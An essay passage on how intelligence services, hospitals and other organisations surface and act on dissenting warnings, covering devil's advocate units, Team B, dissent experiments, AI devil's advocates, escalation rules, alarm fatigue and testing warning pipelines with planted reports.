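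INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book from an Israeli research institute, also reports that the unit has been most effective when the head of Military Intelligence trusted the unit's head. Similar efforts at the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, and the Shin Bet did not succeed. Before October 2023, the unit's head warned senior officers about Gaza but could not persuade them. Bar-Joseph concludes that the mechanisms for raising doubts inside Israel's research bodies failed then, as they had in 1973. Kuperwasser, in *The "Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October*, calls for rethinking these checks and how the services train analysts and assemble research teams.

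### The Red Cell and Team B

CIA director George Tenet created the Red Cell, a small unit for unconventional thinking, the day after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its members, mostly the agency's own analysts, worked first on terrorism and later on nearly every subject. They could read secret intelligence and wrote short papers for senior officials. One, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, was about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. According to a note on the paper, the Red Cell's job was to provoke thought.

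Papers like this rarely give a probability, so nobody can score their accuracy later, and there is no public record of how often they changed a decision. Directors have kept the Red Cell for a long time, so they evidently found it worthwhile, but a list of correct warnings would be stronger evidence of its value.

A red team that plays the adversary can produce a clearer result, though the organisation may not accept it. Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) describes Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002 in which a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy. His forces sank much of the American fleet with a sudden missile and small-boat attack. The organisers refloated the ships and continued, because thousands of people were waiting to practise other things. But they also restricted what Van Riper could do next, which made the later American victory almost meaningless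 as a test.

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let panels of outsiders, known as Team B, use the agency's secret files to challenge its estimates of Soviet forces. The most influential panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet intentions. Its organisers chose members already known to take a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did. They were therefore real dissenters, selected for their conclusion. Team B got attention easily. Its famous members overwhelmed the CIA's much younger analysts when the two sides met that November, and its findings soon reached the press.

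Cahn's *Killing Détente* (1998) compares Team B's claims with what happened. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviets had a way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one. If analysts count missing evidence in favour of a threat, failing to find evidence cannot lower their estimate of it.

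Pipes and his supporters replied that the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile programmes before and paid too little attention to Soviet military doctrine. They had a point about the past, but a CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets were modernising their strategic forces, so Team B had pushed in the wrong direction. Team B's members were more persuasive than a devil's advocate would have been because they believed their case, but their sincerity didn't make them more accurate.

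### What happens when people know the dissent is an act?

Two laboratory experiments compared real dissent with assigned dissent. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and colleagues, 2001), groups discussed a personal injury lawsuit. Some groups had a member who really disagreed, and others had one who had been told to play devil's advocate. The role-player led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A companion experiment, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested three versions of the role. The group either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the majority's, or knew that the advocate believed the position they argued. Real dissenters prompted more and better solutions than any of the three versions.

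The result for the last version is surprising because the advocate was sincere and the group knew it. Assigning the role seems to be enough to weaken a dissent. Perhaps listeners feel that they are watching a procedure and don't need to work out why an intelligent colleague disagrees. But the sessions were short, nobody's career was at stake, and the measurements were of how people thought, which is only indirectly related to whether a warning would be right.

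Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied more experienced participants, 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one had preferred a different option from the other two. Half the groups also used a devil's advocate. The researchers looked at which further information each group asked for. Groups tend to request material that supports their favourite, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. This was partly because groups that disagreed were less confident and so had more reason to look at contrary material.

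In a later study, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem like the one that Mansuri and colleagues set their AI agents. No member could find the best of four candidates without the others' information. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong choice almost never found the best candidate. Groups that started out divided did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, and better still when one member started with the right one. A mistaken dissenter can therefore be useful, because the argument brings out facts the group would otherwise leave unmentioned.

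Devil's advocacy still does some good compared with no disagreement. In a laboratory study of business decisions, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups using it made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to go on working together, so judging the methods by participants' satisfaction would have favored the one that produced worse recommendations.

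Intelligence services also use structured analytic techniques to try to get the benefits of disagreement from a single analyst. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

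Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 intelligence analysts, randomly assigning some to use it. The analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful but slightly worse at estimating probabilities. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61 per cent. This kind of pooling can hide a lone warning, but on that task it was much more accurate than the technique, which is meant to protect unusual explanations.

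The cancelled leave shows one reason the technique may disappoint. An analyst could reasonably mark it as consistent with both an attack and an exercise, so it would count against neither and leave the ranking unchanged. Heuer told analysts to ask how well each item distinguishes between the explanations, but a simple mark in a table can't record the eight-to-one ratio from the thousand-week example.

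### Devil's advocates made of software

A language model can argue against any judgment in seconds, and it has no career to lose. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave groups an AI system's recommendation and added a second AI as devil's advocate. When the second AI argued against the recommendation, it showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on the first, which would be a useful defence against automation bias.

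In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had 12 groups, each with three seniors and one junior, make decisions with and without an AI devil's advocate. With the AI, participants described a more flexible atmosphere and were more satisfied with the discussion and the result, especially the juniors. The study examined how people felt and whether they spoke up, so we don't know whether their decisions improved. The experiment by Schweiger and colleagues suggests that satisfaction is a poor indicator of accuracy.

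The same research group has designed a system that would suit the tenth analyst better. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that rewords a minority member's private message and presents it to the group as the AI's own objection, so the dissenter stays anonymous. In an intelligence service, though, this could hide the most valuable part of the warning, which is that a human source has reported something new. Colleagues who took the warning for a machine's routine objection could not ask the analyst about it.

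The experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Ma and Zhang suggested that more argument from AI models adds little if none of them checks anything new. An AI told to object to the nine analysts' estimate, with access only to the old file, would have nothing new to check. It could write equally persuasive cases for an attack this week and an attack next week.

### Does an objection on demand count as evidence?

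Suppose a real analyst dissents in 30 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. By Bayes' rule, the mere fact that this analyst has dissented raises the chance of an attack from a base rate of 2 per cent to about 11 per cent. A devil's advocate objects every week, whether or not an attack is coming, so the mere fact of the objection leaves the chance at 2 per cent.

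What the advocate says can still matter. Suppose a good advocate searching the files finds an important overlooked report before 40 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of quiet weeks. Finding one raises the chance of an attack from about 2 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. The increase comes from the report itself, since the assignment to object only gave someone a reason to look for it.

In April 2003, Colonel Shlomo Kashi, then head of Israel's devil's advocate unit, was teaching a class of naval intelligence officers, who chose to discuss whether Hezbollah had anti-ship weapons. Officially it had none. Kashi asked whether Iran made such missiles, whether it would refuse to give them to Hezbollah, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. The answers suggested that Hezbollah either had the missiles or soon would. This was only an inference, but Kashi then went back to the databases and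 found several reports that Hezbollah already had shore-to-ship missiles. Some of the reports pointed to a model called the C-802.

Kashi wrote to naval intelligence the next day and got no answer. Its researchers had drafted a reply saying that they knew of the reports and that Iran would have no reason to give such an advanced weapon to a terrorist group, but they never sent it. Kashi checked for new information every month but did not raise the matter with them again. On 14 July 2006, during the war in Lebanon, a C-802 struck the Israeli warship *Hanit* and killed four of the crew. The navy's inquiry blamed a lack of intelligence until Kashi came forward and described his letter. He had heard by chance that the chief of staff was about to review the inquiry's findings.

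Kashi's letter failed even though it contained evidence. A reader who expects the devil's advocate to object to everything may give a real discovery no more attention than a debating point. Major Y. used the same expectation to his advantage, since the devil's advocate label protected him from ridicule. Presumably the label also gave his colleagues a reason to take the theory less seriously.

An organisation can even turn a sincere dissenter into a devil's advocate. During the Vietnam War, George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, repeatedly argued against escalation, and the Johnson administration came to treat him as its official doubter. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that Ball felt good because he had spoken and the others felt good because they had listened, while the war continued to grow. Ball did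 at least make his case to the president. But a leader who has heard objections may feel more entitled to go ahead than one who has heard none. The bolstering that Nemeth and colleagues found in their experiment suggests how this could happen.

### The case for a second agency

A rival agency can avoid some of these problems, because its analysts believe what they write and may know something others don't. In *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Hoover Institution, 2025), Roll examines whether Israel relies too heavily on Military Intelligence, which has the largest strategic analysis unit and leads the annual national assessment. Israel has no equivalent of the American director of national intelligence or Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee to bring the agencies' analysis together.

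In 1963 an Israeli commission recommended strengthening the Foreign Ministry's research department as a counterweight to Military Intelligence. After the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission repeated that recommendation and also called for an analysis unit in the Mossad and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. In 2004 a parliamentary team proposed making the Mossad responsible for political and strategic intelligence. Governments carried out only some of these proposals. Roll mainly blames inertia, opposition from Military Intelligence and politicians' lack of interest.

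A better objection is that Israel's most urgent threats are military, which is an argument for letting soldiers lead the analysis. Former Military Intelligence officers Even, who wrote the Lebanon papers, and Amos Granit have also argued that moving the main responsibility to a civilian body would be expensive. Roll recommends only a thorough review, not replacing Military Intelligence.

The historical case for a rival agency is stronger when the rival has its own sources. In 1973 the Mossad had an exceptionally well-placed Egyptian source, and its head, Zvi Zamir, took the danger of war more seriously than Military Intelligence did. In 2023 Military Intelligence shared responsibility for Gaza with the Shin Bet, and both misjudged Hamas. Roll points out that the political leadership held the same central belief as the two agencies and had built its policy on it. The Shin Bet had its own evidence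 that night, from the SIM cards, but its officers interpreted it much as everyone else did.

The thousand-week example gives a rough idea of what a second agency could add. Suppose each agency warns before half of the 20 attacks and in 10 per cent of the 980 quiet weeks, and the government takes precautions whenever either one warns.

| Arrangement | Attacks with a warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
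| One agency | 10 | 98 |
| Two agencies whose errors are independent | 15 | 186 |
| Two agencies that always make the same errors | 10 | 98 |

Independent agencies would catch five more attacks but raise 88 more false alarms. Agencies that always made the same errors would add only the expense of a second payroll, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Real agencies fall somewhere between these extremes, depending largely on whether they recruit their own sources. Two agencies that approach the same people or tap the same cables may also interfere with each other's work.

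Having two agencies can also make it unclear which one has to give the warning. In October 2023 the Gaza Division's commander was apparently reassured by the silence of both Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet, and each agency could be reassured by the other's silence in the same way. If the agencies disagree, somebody has to choose between them. Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, quotes Moshe Ya'alon, a former head of Military Intelligence who became defence minister, as saying that a policymaker who adopts an intelligence assessment shares responsibility for it. A minister who received two assessments would find that responsibility harder to deny, but could also choose the more convenient one.

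## Which design choices keep an unusual report moving upward, and what do they cost?

Devil's advocates and rival agencies can produce more disagreement, but a dissenting report still has to get through the pipeline. Eight changes to the pipeline could each help a warning like the tenth analyst's reach someone who can check it. Intelligence services publish few trials of such changes, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, airports, drug regulators and missile-warning centres.

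In the table, "tested" means researchers have compared results with and without the change, at least in another field. "Used but unmeasured" means organisations rely on something similar, but the evidence here doesn't show how much it adds. "Only argued" means the case for the change rests on reasoning alone.

| Design choice | Loss it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collect judgments before showing any score | Analysts drift towards the majority | Tested |
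| Record what evidence each analyst saw | Shared evidence counts many times over | Only argued |
| Keep the original report attached to the score | The reason for a warning disappears | Used but unmeasured |
| Escalate on the highest credible estimate, the spread or the severity | Averaging hides one high estimate | Used but unmeasured |
| Check at a low threshold and act at a higher one | Nobody looks at a warning too weak to act on | Used but unmeasured |
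| Require a named person and a written reason to close a dissent | Someone closes a report without checking it | Used but unmeasured |
| Link weak reports over time | Each report looks trivial alone | Used but unmeasured |
| Let an analyst bypass one level | One superior blocks a warning | Used but unmeasured |

### Collect judgments before showing any score

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) gave people a number either before or after the background information for an estimate. On average, the estimates of those who saw the number first were 51 per cent as far from it as the true value was, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw it afterwards. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews similarly influenced people's opinions more when they came before the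 reviews than after.

Software can reduce anchoring by hiding the score and colleagues' estimates until an analyst has entered a judgment. It should then keep that first entry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment still moved about halfway towards an AI system's advice, and time pressure strengthened the effect. If the tenth analyst saw the median of 2 per cent and moved halfway towards it, their estimate would fall from 40 to 21 per cent. This would lower the mean from 5.8 to 3.9 per cent, just below the 4 per cent alert threshold.

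*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 German breast-cancer screening sites where radiologists could use an AI "safety net". A radiologist first read the X-ray images without this help. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the software had flagged the images, an alert appeared and the radiologist had to reconsider. Alerts appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer.

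After statistical adjustment, the AI group's cancer detection rate was 17.6 per cent higher than that of the group without AI, and its recall rate was no higher. But radiologists chose when to use the software, and some of the researchers worked for its maker. The study also didn't compare alerts shown before a reading with alerts shown after it, so the evidence about order comes from the smaller experiments.

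First judgments may be worse when analysts work alone and can't learn from one another, but analysts can revise them after seeing the others' estimates. If the record holds the first estimate, the revised one and the reason for the change, a reviewer can distinguish an analyst who learned that the source had lied from one who gave in to the others.

### Record what evidence each analyst saw

Software can log which reports each analyst opened, and the analyst can mark the few that an estimate depends on. In the ten-analyst example, a reviewer would see from the log that only one person had read about the cancelled leave.

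In the mathematics of pooling, the right combined estimate depends on who knows what. But a log of opened files is a crude measure of what analysts know, because people open reports without reading them. Asking analysts to mark what they relied on helps, but it adds perhaps a minute per estimate.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who are building such a system, goes much further. It proposes that a searchable log of analysts' reasoning replace the finished report as the main product. Each item would carry its source, the software action that brought it to an analyst's attention, and every decision analysts made about it. Analysts would record how reliable they thought a source was and how much weight it deserved. Nobody could revise these entries, so the service could later score the original judgments and trace an error to a particular weight.

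The practitioners argue that the log would let a service measure accuracy and diagnose mistakes, but they don't claim it would make analysts more accurate. They acknowledge that they have no long track record yet.

Under the proposal, customers would question the log through an AI chat system, which might leave out a lone dissent just as a written summary can. Permanent records may also make analysts reluctant to enter a hunch. A service could reduce that reluctance by promising to keep low-confidence entries out of performance reviews, though analysts would have to trust the promise.

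### Keep the original report attached to the score

At about 2:26 am on 3 June 1980, screens at the US Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, traced the false warning to a faulty chip that had put the number 2 in place of some zeros in messages from NORAD, the US–Canadian command that analysed the warning data.

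The command posts also received data directly from the satellites and from one type of radar, and neither showed a launch. Staff recognised the error within minutes, partly for this reason and partly because the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between posts. Afterwards, under most conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to compare the direct data with NORAD's messages before alerting the bombers.

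The original data revealed a falsely high number that night and could also reveal a falsely low one. An official who reads only "5.8 per cent" has little to question. If the score comes with the tenth analyst's sentence about cancelled leave, the official can ask whether anyone has checked the source.

Whenever one estimate is far from the others, software could show a sentence or two in the dissenter's own words, with a link to the full report. Attaching every report in full would defeat the purpose of a pipeline.

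### Escalate on the highest credible estimate, the spread or the severity

A service can run a second rule alongside the average, such as sending a question to a reviewer if any credible estimate exceeds 20 per cent, if the highest and lowest estimates differ by more than 20 points, or if the event would be catastrophic. The ten-analyst case meets all three conditions, and would still meet them if the service consulted another hundred people who all said 2 per cent.

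"Credible" needs a narrow definition, or the majority will use it to exclude dissenters. The definition could require only that the analyst name a specific report or observation that nobody has shown to be false.

German screening already acts on the highest level of concern. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and the case goes to a conference if either is suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues recorded 8,032 examinations in the AI group that went to a conference although the software had tagged them as normal. The conferences recalled 1,905 of these women for further tests, and 20 had cancer.

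Finding each of those 20 cancers therefore took about 400 conferences and led to recalls for about 94 women who didn't have cancer. Dismissing every case the software classified as normal would have spared nearly 1,900 women a recall but missed the 20 cancers. A health service can weigh the recalls against the missed cancers because it knows both numbers, whereas intelligence services rarely know how many real warnings a rule would save.

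EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, uses a severity rule for drug safety reports. Its *Signal management* describes a list of medical conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. EMA gives reports of these conditions special attention "irrespective of statistical criteria". A service could draw up a similar list of events, such as an invasion or a nuclear test, for which one specific report is enough to start a check.

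Rules based on the highest estimate produce more false alarms as a group grows. Suppose each analyst has a 2 per cent chance in any week of making an honest but badly mistaken high estimate, independently of the others. At least one of ten analysts will do so in 18 per cent of weeks, and at least one of twenty in 33 per cent. The service can tolerate this only if the first response to an alarm requires few resources.

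### Check at a low threshold and act at a higher one

The cost-loss rule gives each action its own threshold, so a phone call should need much less evidence than a mobilisation. The American missile-warning system of 1980 had three stages. Duty officers first conferred about anything that resembled a launch. The second stage brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the third included the president.

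Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine first-stage conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, almost seven a day, and another 147 held to assess possible threats to North America. Only four cases reached the second stage, and none reached the third. No attack came during that period, so the figures show that the system could handle many false alarms, but not that it would have caught a real attack.

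The German screening programme narrows cases down in a similar way, and its outcomes are known. Of the women in the study, 11.8 per cent had their cases considered at a conference, 4.2 per cent had further tests, 1.0 per cent were advised to have a biopsy and 0.6 per cent had cancer.

The low threshold should apply to the highest estimate or the spread, not to the average, and it will need adjusting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how a system tested on 115,973 past mammograms needed a new threshold after researchers connected it to 12 working sites, because the new cases differed from the old ones.

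Checks can also trigger actions by accident. On 3 June 1980, a duty officer at the Pentagon called a second-stage conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference set off routine preparations, and a Pacific Command aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that all was clear. A first check should therefore not trigger any movement of forces.

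### Require a named person and a written reason to close a dissent

The FBI analyst who closed the Phoenix lead in 2001 only had to write "no action at this time". Software that enforced a duty to reply could reject that entry until a named person had recorded what they checked.

Hospital software often asks doctors for a reason when they override an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them. In 650 of those cases, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These may have been sensible plans, but they aren't reasons to think the alert was wrong.

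An intelligence service should treat the comment "will check the source" as a reason to keep the report open, and the software should request the result on a set date. Some doctors also wrote that they were leaving the decision to another physician. Requiring that one person be named for the task would at least show whether the second person had accepted it.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have found it feasible to require doctors to justify overriding the most serious alerts. Feasibility doesn't show that the requirement prevents mistakes, and busy officials under a similar rule may paste in the same reason each time. But even a poor reason gives the dissenter something to answer, which Williams never had.

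### Link weak reports over time

Reports that look trivial separately can be significant together. Suppose the chance of an attack is 2 per cent and a weak sign is three times as likely before an attack as in a quiet week. One such sign raises the chance to about 6 per cent, and three independent signs raise it to about 36 per cent. If the three signs were reported to different analysts, each might close their report without knowing about the other two.

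The Cipher Brief's practitioners propose attaching each report to a lasting record of the person, unit or place it concerns. A reviewer could then notice a gradual change, such as the growing truck convoy along the Gaza fence.

Drug-safety researchers use a formal version of this method. *Real-world disproportionality analysis of sleep disturbances associated with antiseizure medications in epilepsy* flagged a possible side effect only if at least three reports about the drug mentioned it and it made up a larger share of that drug's reports than of other drugs' reports, by more than chance would easily explain. Suppose 3 of 60 reports about one drug mention insomnia, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about the others. The odds of a report mentioning insomnia are about ten times as high for the first drug, and even a cautious estimate puts them more than three times as high, so three cases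 are enough to justify a closer look.

A service can judge whether three cancelled leaves are unusual only if it has kept the other 100,000 reports, including the routine ones. It also has to know where each report came from. If the three weak signs all repeat one informant's rumour, the chance of an attack is still about 6 per cent, but linking them could make people think it is 36 per cent. A rule that requires three reports would also miss the tenth analyst's single report, so the severity rule has to run beside it.

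### Let an analyst bypass one level

Several of the warnings lost before October 2023, and Siman-Tov's in 1973, got no further than one superior. In England, Martha's Rule now gives hospital staff, patients and families a way around a similar obstacle. They can ask a different medical team for an urgent review if they think nobody is responding to a patient's decline. The National Health Service (NHS) created the rule after the death of a patient called Martha Mills.

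NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls over 19 months. The reviewing team found acute deterioration in 32 per cent of cases. The share was 60 per cent for staff calls, 29 per cent for family calls and 20 per cent for patient calls. Of the deteriorating patients, 574 needed more intensive or specialist care, and another 1,930 needed some other change in treatment.

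People also caught deterioration that an automated score had missed. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score triggers a review. Of the 2,255 deteriorating patients who had a score before the call, 1,816 (81 per cent) scored too low to trigger a review. More than two-thirds of those 1,816 then received different treatment or moved to another level of care.

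This doesn't mean that the score misses 81 per cent of deteriorating patients, because people have less reason to call when a high score has already brought a doctor, so the calls come disproportionately from cases the score missed. Some of the patients might also have received the same treatment a few hours later without a call. NHS England warns against using the data to compare the two methods. NHS England (2026) says a fuller national evaluation will follow. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the rule will reach all hospital emergency departments by March 2028.

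Commanders might fear that a bypass would swamp senior officers and weaken the chain of command. In March 2026, the hospitals that sent in data averaged between five and six calls each, of which fewer than one came from staff. Intelligence analysts might use a bypass more, or be too afraid to use it at all. Limiting the bypass to one level keeps most of the hierarchy intact. In 2023, that would have been enough to take V.'s email from the Gaza Division to Southern Command.

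### The review budget

Most of these choices create work for reviewers. Suppose a service receives 2,000 dissenting reports a year, ten of them genuine warnings, and each report takes two hours to review. Reviewing them all takes 4,000 hours, roughly a year's work for two or three people. That is 400 hours of review for each genuine warning recognised if the reviewers recognise all ten, and 800 if they recognise only five.

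Reviewers will also pass on some false alarms. If they wrongly believe 5 per cent of the other 1,990 reports, senior officials will receive about 100 false warnings along with the five or ten real ones.

A quick first look could reduce reviewing time. Spending 15 minutes on every report and two hours on the most worrying quarter of them would take 1,500 hours a year, 2,500 fewer than without the first look. If the first look kept nine of the ten genuine warnings and reviewers recognised half of those, the service would find 4.5 a year instead of five, and would spend about 333 hours on each one found instead of 800.

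This calculation assumes that the first look is good at spotting genuine warnings. Unusual ones may seem trivial at first, as the cancelled leave does. If the first look did no better than chance, it would keep only a quarter of the genuine warnings, and the service would find 1.25 a year, spending 1,200 hours for each one found. A classifier trained to predict when a minority is right could fail in the same way, so a service should test any such shortcut on old cases before relying on it.

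### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals have found that people who see many false alarms often start dismissing them by habit, and then dismiss real ones too, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The budget makes no allowance for the two-thousandth report getting less attention than the first.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87 per cent. It also describes a large hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective rules, which cut alerts by 75 per cent and made staff more willing to accept them. The review doesn't report how many useful alerts were lost, but if the cut had removed only insignificant ones, the useful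 share would have risen from 8 to 32 per cent.

The number of alerts probably matters in itself. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses assessed themselves, and only once, so busier wards may explain part of the difference.

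Rarity also makes the reviewers' task harder. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments have repeatedly found that people searching images, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If 2,000 reports contained ten genuine warnings, reviewers would see one in every 200 reports.

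A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that staff may override an alert because it duplicates another or because they know of a valid exception, and recommends also monitoring response times, reasons for overrides and later harm. A lack of complaints can mislead too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that they had stopped relying on them.

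The timing of alerts is easier to fix. Staff in the same interviews quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. A service could send urgent dissents straight to a duty reviewer and hold the rest for review at a set hour each day, instead of interrupting analysts.

### Flooding and gaming

An adversary who learned that every dissent gets two hours of review could easily create false ones by planting rumours with several informants or repeatedly moving a unit to the border. Adding 2,000 false reports would double the work. If the service still had only 4,000 hours and chose reports at random, it would review about half of the genuine warnings.

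By 2025, the project behind curl, an open-source program that transfers data between computers, was already receiving a flood of worthless reports written with AI. The senders, though, wanted the rewards that the project paid for finding security flaws. According to CoClaw, a website that relays figures from curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, about 5 per cent of reports in early 2025 were genuine. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each. At those rates, the project spent between 30 and 240 working hours for every real flaw it found.

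Stenberg's countermeasures mostly failed. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that people labelled every report critical. A form asking senders whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned senders could open new accounts. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 because it had concluded that rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

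Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports had since disappeared and that reports had become better and more numerous. Removing the money probably helped, but AI tools were also improving quickly, so the two effects are hard to separate. The larger number of good reports still meant more work for the team.

Removing rewards wouldn't stop a hostile state from flooding a service with false reports. The service could limit the damage by grouping reports that share a source, so that a hundred rumours from one informant take up one review instead of a hundred. It could also reserve some review time for reports chosen at random, which an adversary could not crowd out by making fakes look urgent. A sudden surge of false reports also deserves attention, because someone may be trying to hide a real one.

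Analysts may also game the rules. If every estimate above 20 per cent gets a review, an analyst who believes the chance is 10 per cent can enter 21 to get one. One defence is to limit each analyst to ten urgent flags a year. With 200 analysts, the service would then receive at most 2,000, which matches the hypothetical budget. An analyst who had used all ten could still file an ordinary dissent, and events on the severity list could be exempt from the limit. Punishing false alarms would be a worse defence, because most honest warnings of rare events turn out to be false alarms.

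To avoid work, a manager might persuade an analyst to lower an estimate from 40 to 19, or write the same reason on every closed report. A log that preserves the original estimate would expose the change, and an audit of written reasons could expose the repetition.

### Protecting sources

Keeping evidence with a score conflicts with the need to hide where the evidence came from. An informant who reports cancelled leave may be one of a dozen people who could have known about it. Every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and a log of who read what would be valuable to a spy.

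The service could store the original report under its existing restrictions and attach only a reference to it. The dissenter would write a shorter version without identifying details. It might read, "A unit near the border has changed its routine; one new source, unchecked." A reviewer already cleared to read the original would confirm that the shorter version was fair and record whether anyone had checked the source. Other officials would see the shorter version and the reviewer's name.

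This arrangement gives much power to one cleared reviewer, who could share the majority's assumptions. A second reviewer would reduce that risk, but one more person would know the secret. Checking a report can also expose its source, for example if an officer starts asking about a leave roster that few people know exists. The service may then have to look for the same fact another way, such as by photographing the barracks. These points rest only on reasoning, since any trials of such arrangements would be secret.

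### Testing whether warnings get through

A random audit of closed reports is a poor way to find rare mistakes. Suppose that all ten genuine warnings were among 2,000 closed reports. Auditing 5 per cent, or 100 reports, would take 200 hours at two hours each and have only about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. If auditors recognised a genuine warning only half the time, their chance of finding one would fall to 22 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one, they would need to examine about a fifth of the reports.

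Audits are better at measuring common faults. If 30 of the 100 reports had no record of anyone checking the source, the true share would probably be between 22 and 40 per cent. Auditors can also focus on closed reports with a large spread or a severe possible outcome, where a mistake would matter most.

Planted warnings test the pipeline more directly. A small team writes realistic false reports, enters them at the bottom and counts how many reach the right reviewer. If 40 of 50 arrive, the pass rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 per cent. If 160 of 200 arrive, the range narrows to between 74 and 85 per cent. The team can also trace where each missing warning stopped. If a filter dropped eight of the ten lost from the sample of 50, more training for reviewers would help little.

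Airports run tests like this every day. Software adds stored images of guns or bombs to X-rays of real luggage, then tells the security officer whether they spotted the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that officers at one European airport caught 88 per cent of these added threats. But 51 officers who rated a sample of the images judged that 34 per cent contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers may learn to recognise the fakes, so the 88 per cent may overstate how well they would find a real weapon. Planted intelligence reports could have the same weakness if one team writes them all in a similar style.

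The tests may also keep reviewers alert. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10 per cent of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known targets and feedback helped the students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials, with almost no extra false alarms. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit depended on how often the added trials contained the same letter. Planted warnings that always describe troops at a border might therefore make reviewers better at noticing troops but not sabotage. The results may also not apply to reading reports, which is a very different task from finding letters on a screen.

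A planted warning can be dangerous if people mistake it for a real one. On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet missile attack somehow fed into NORAD's live warning display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president aboard. The Archive quotes an account by Robert Gates, later a CIA director, in which the national security adviser heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way and was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing.

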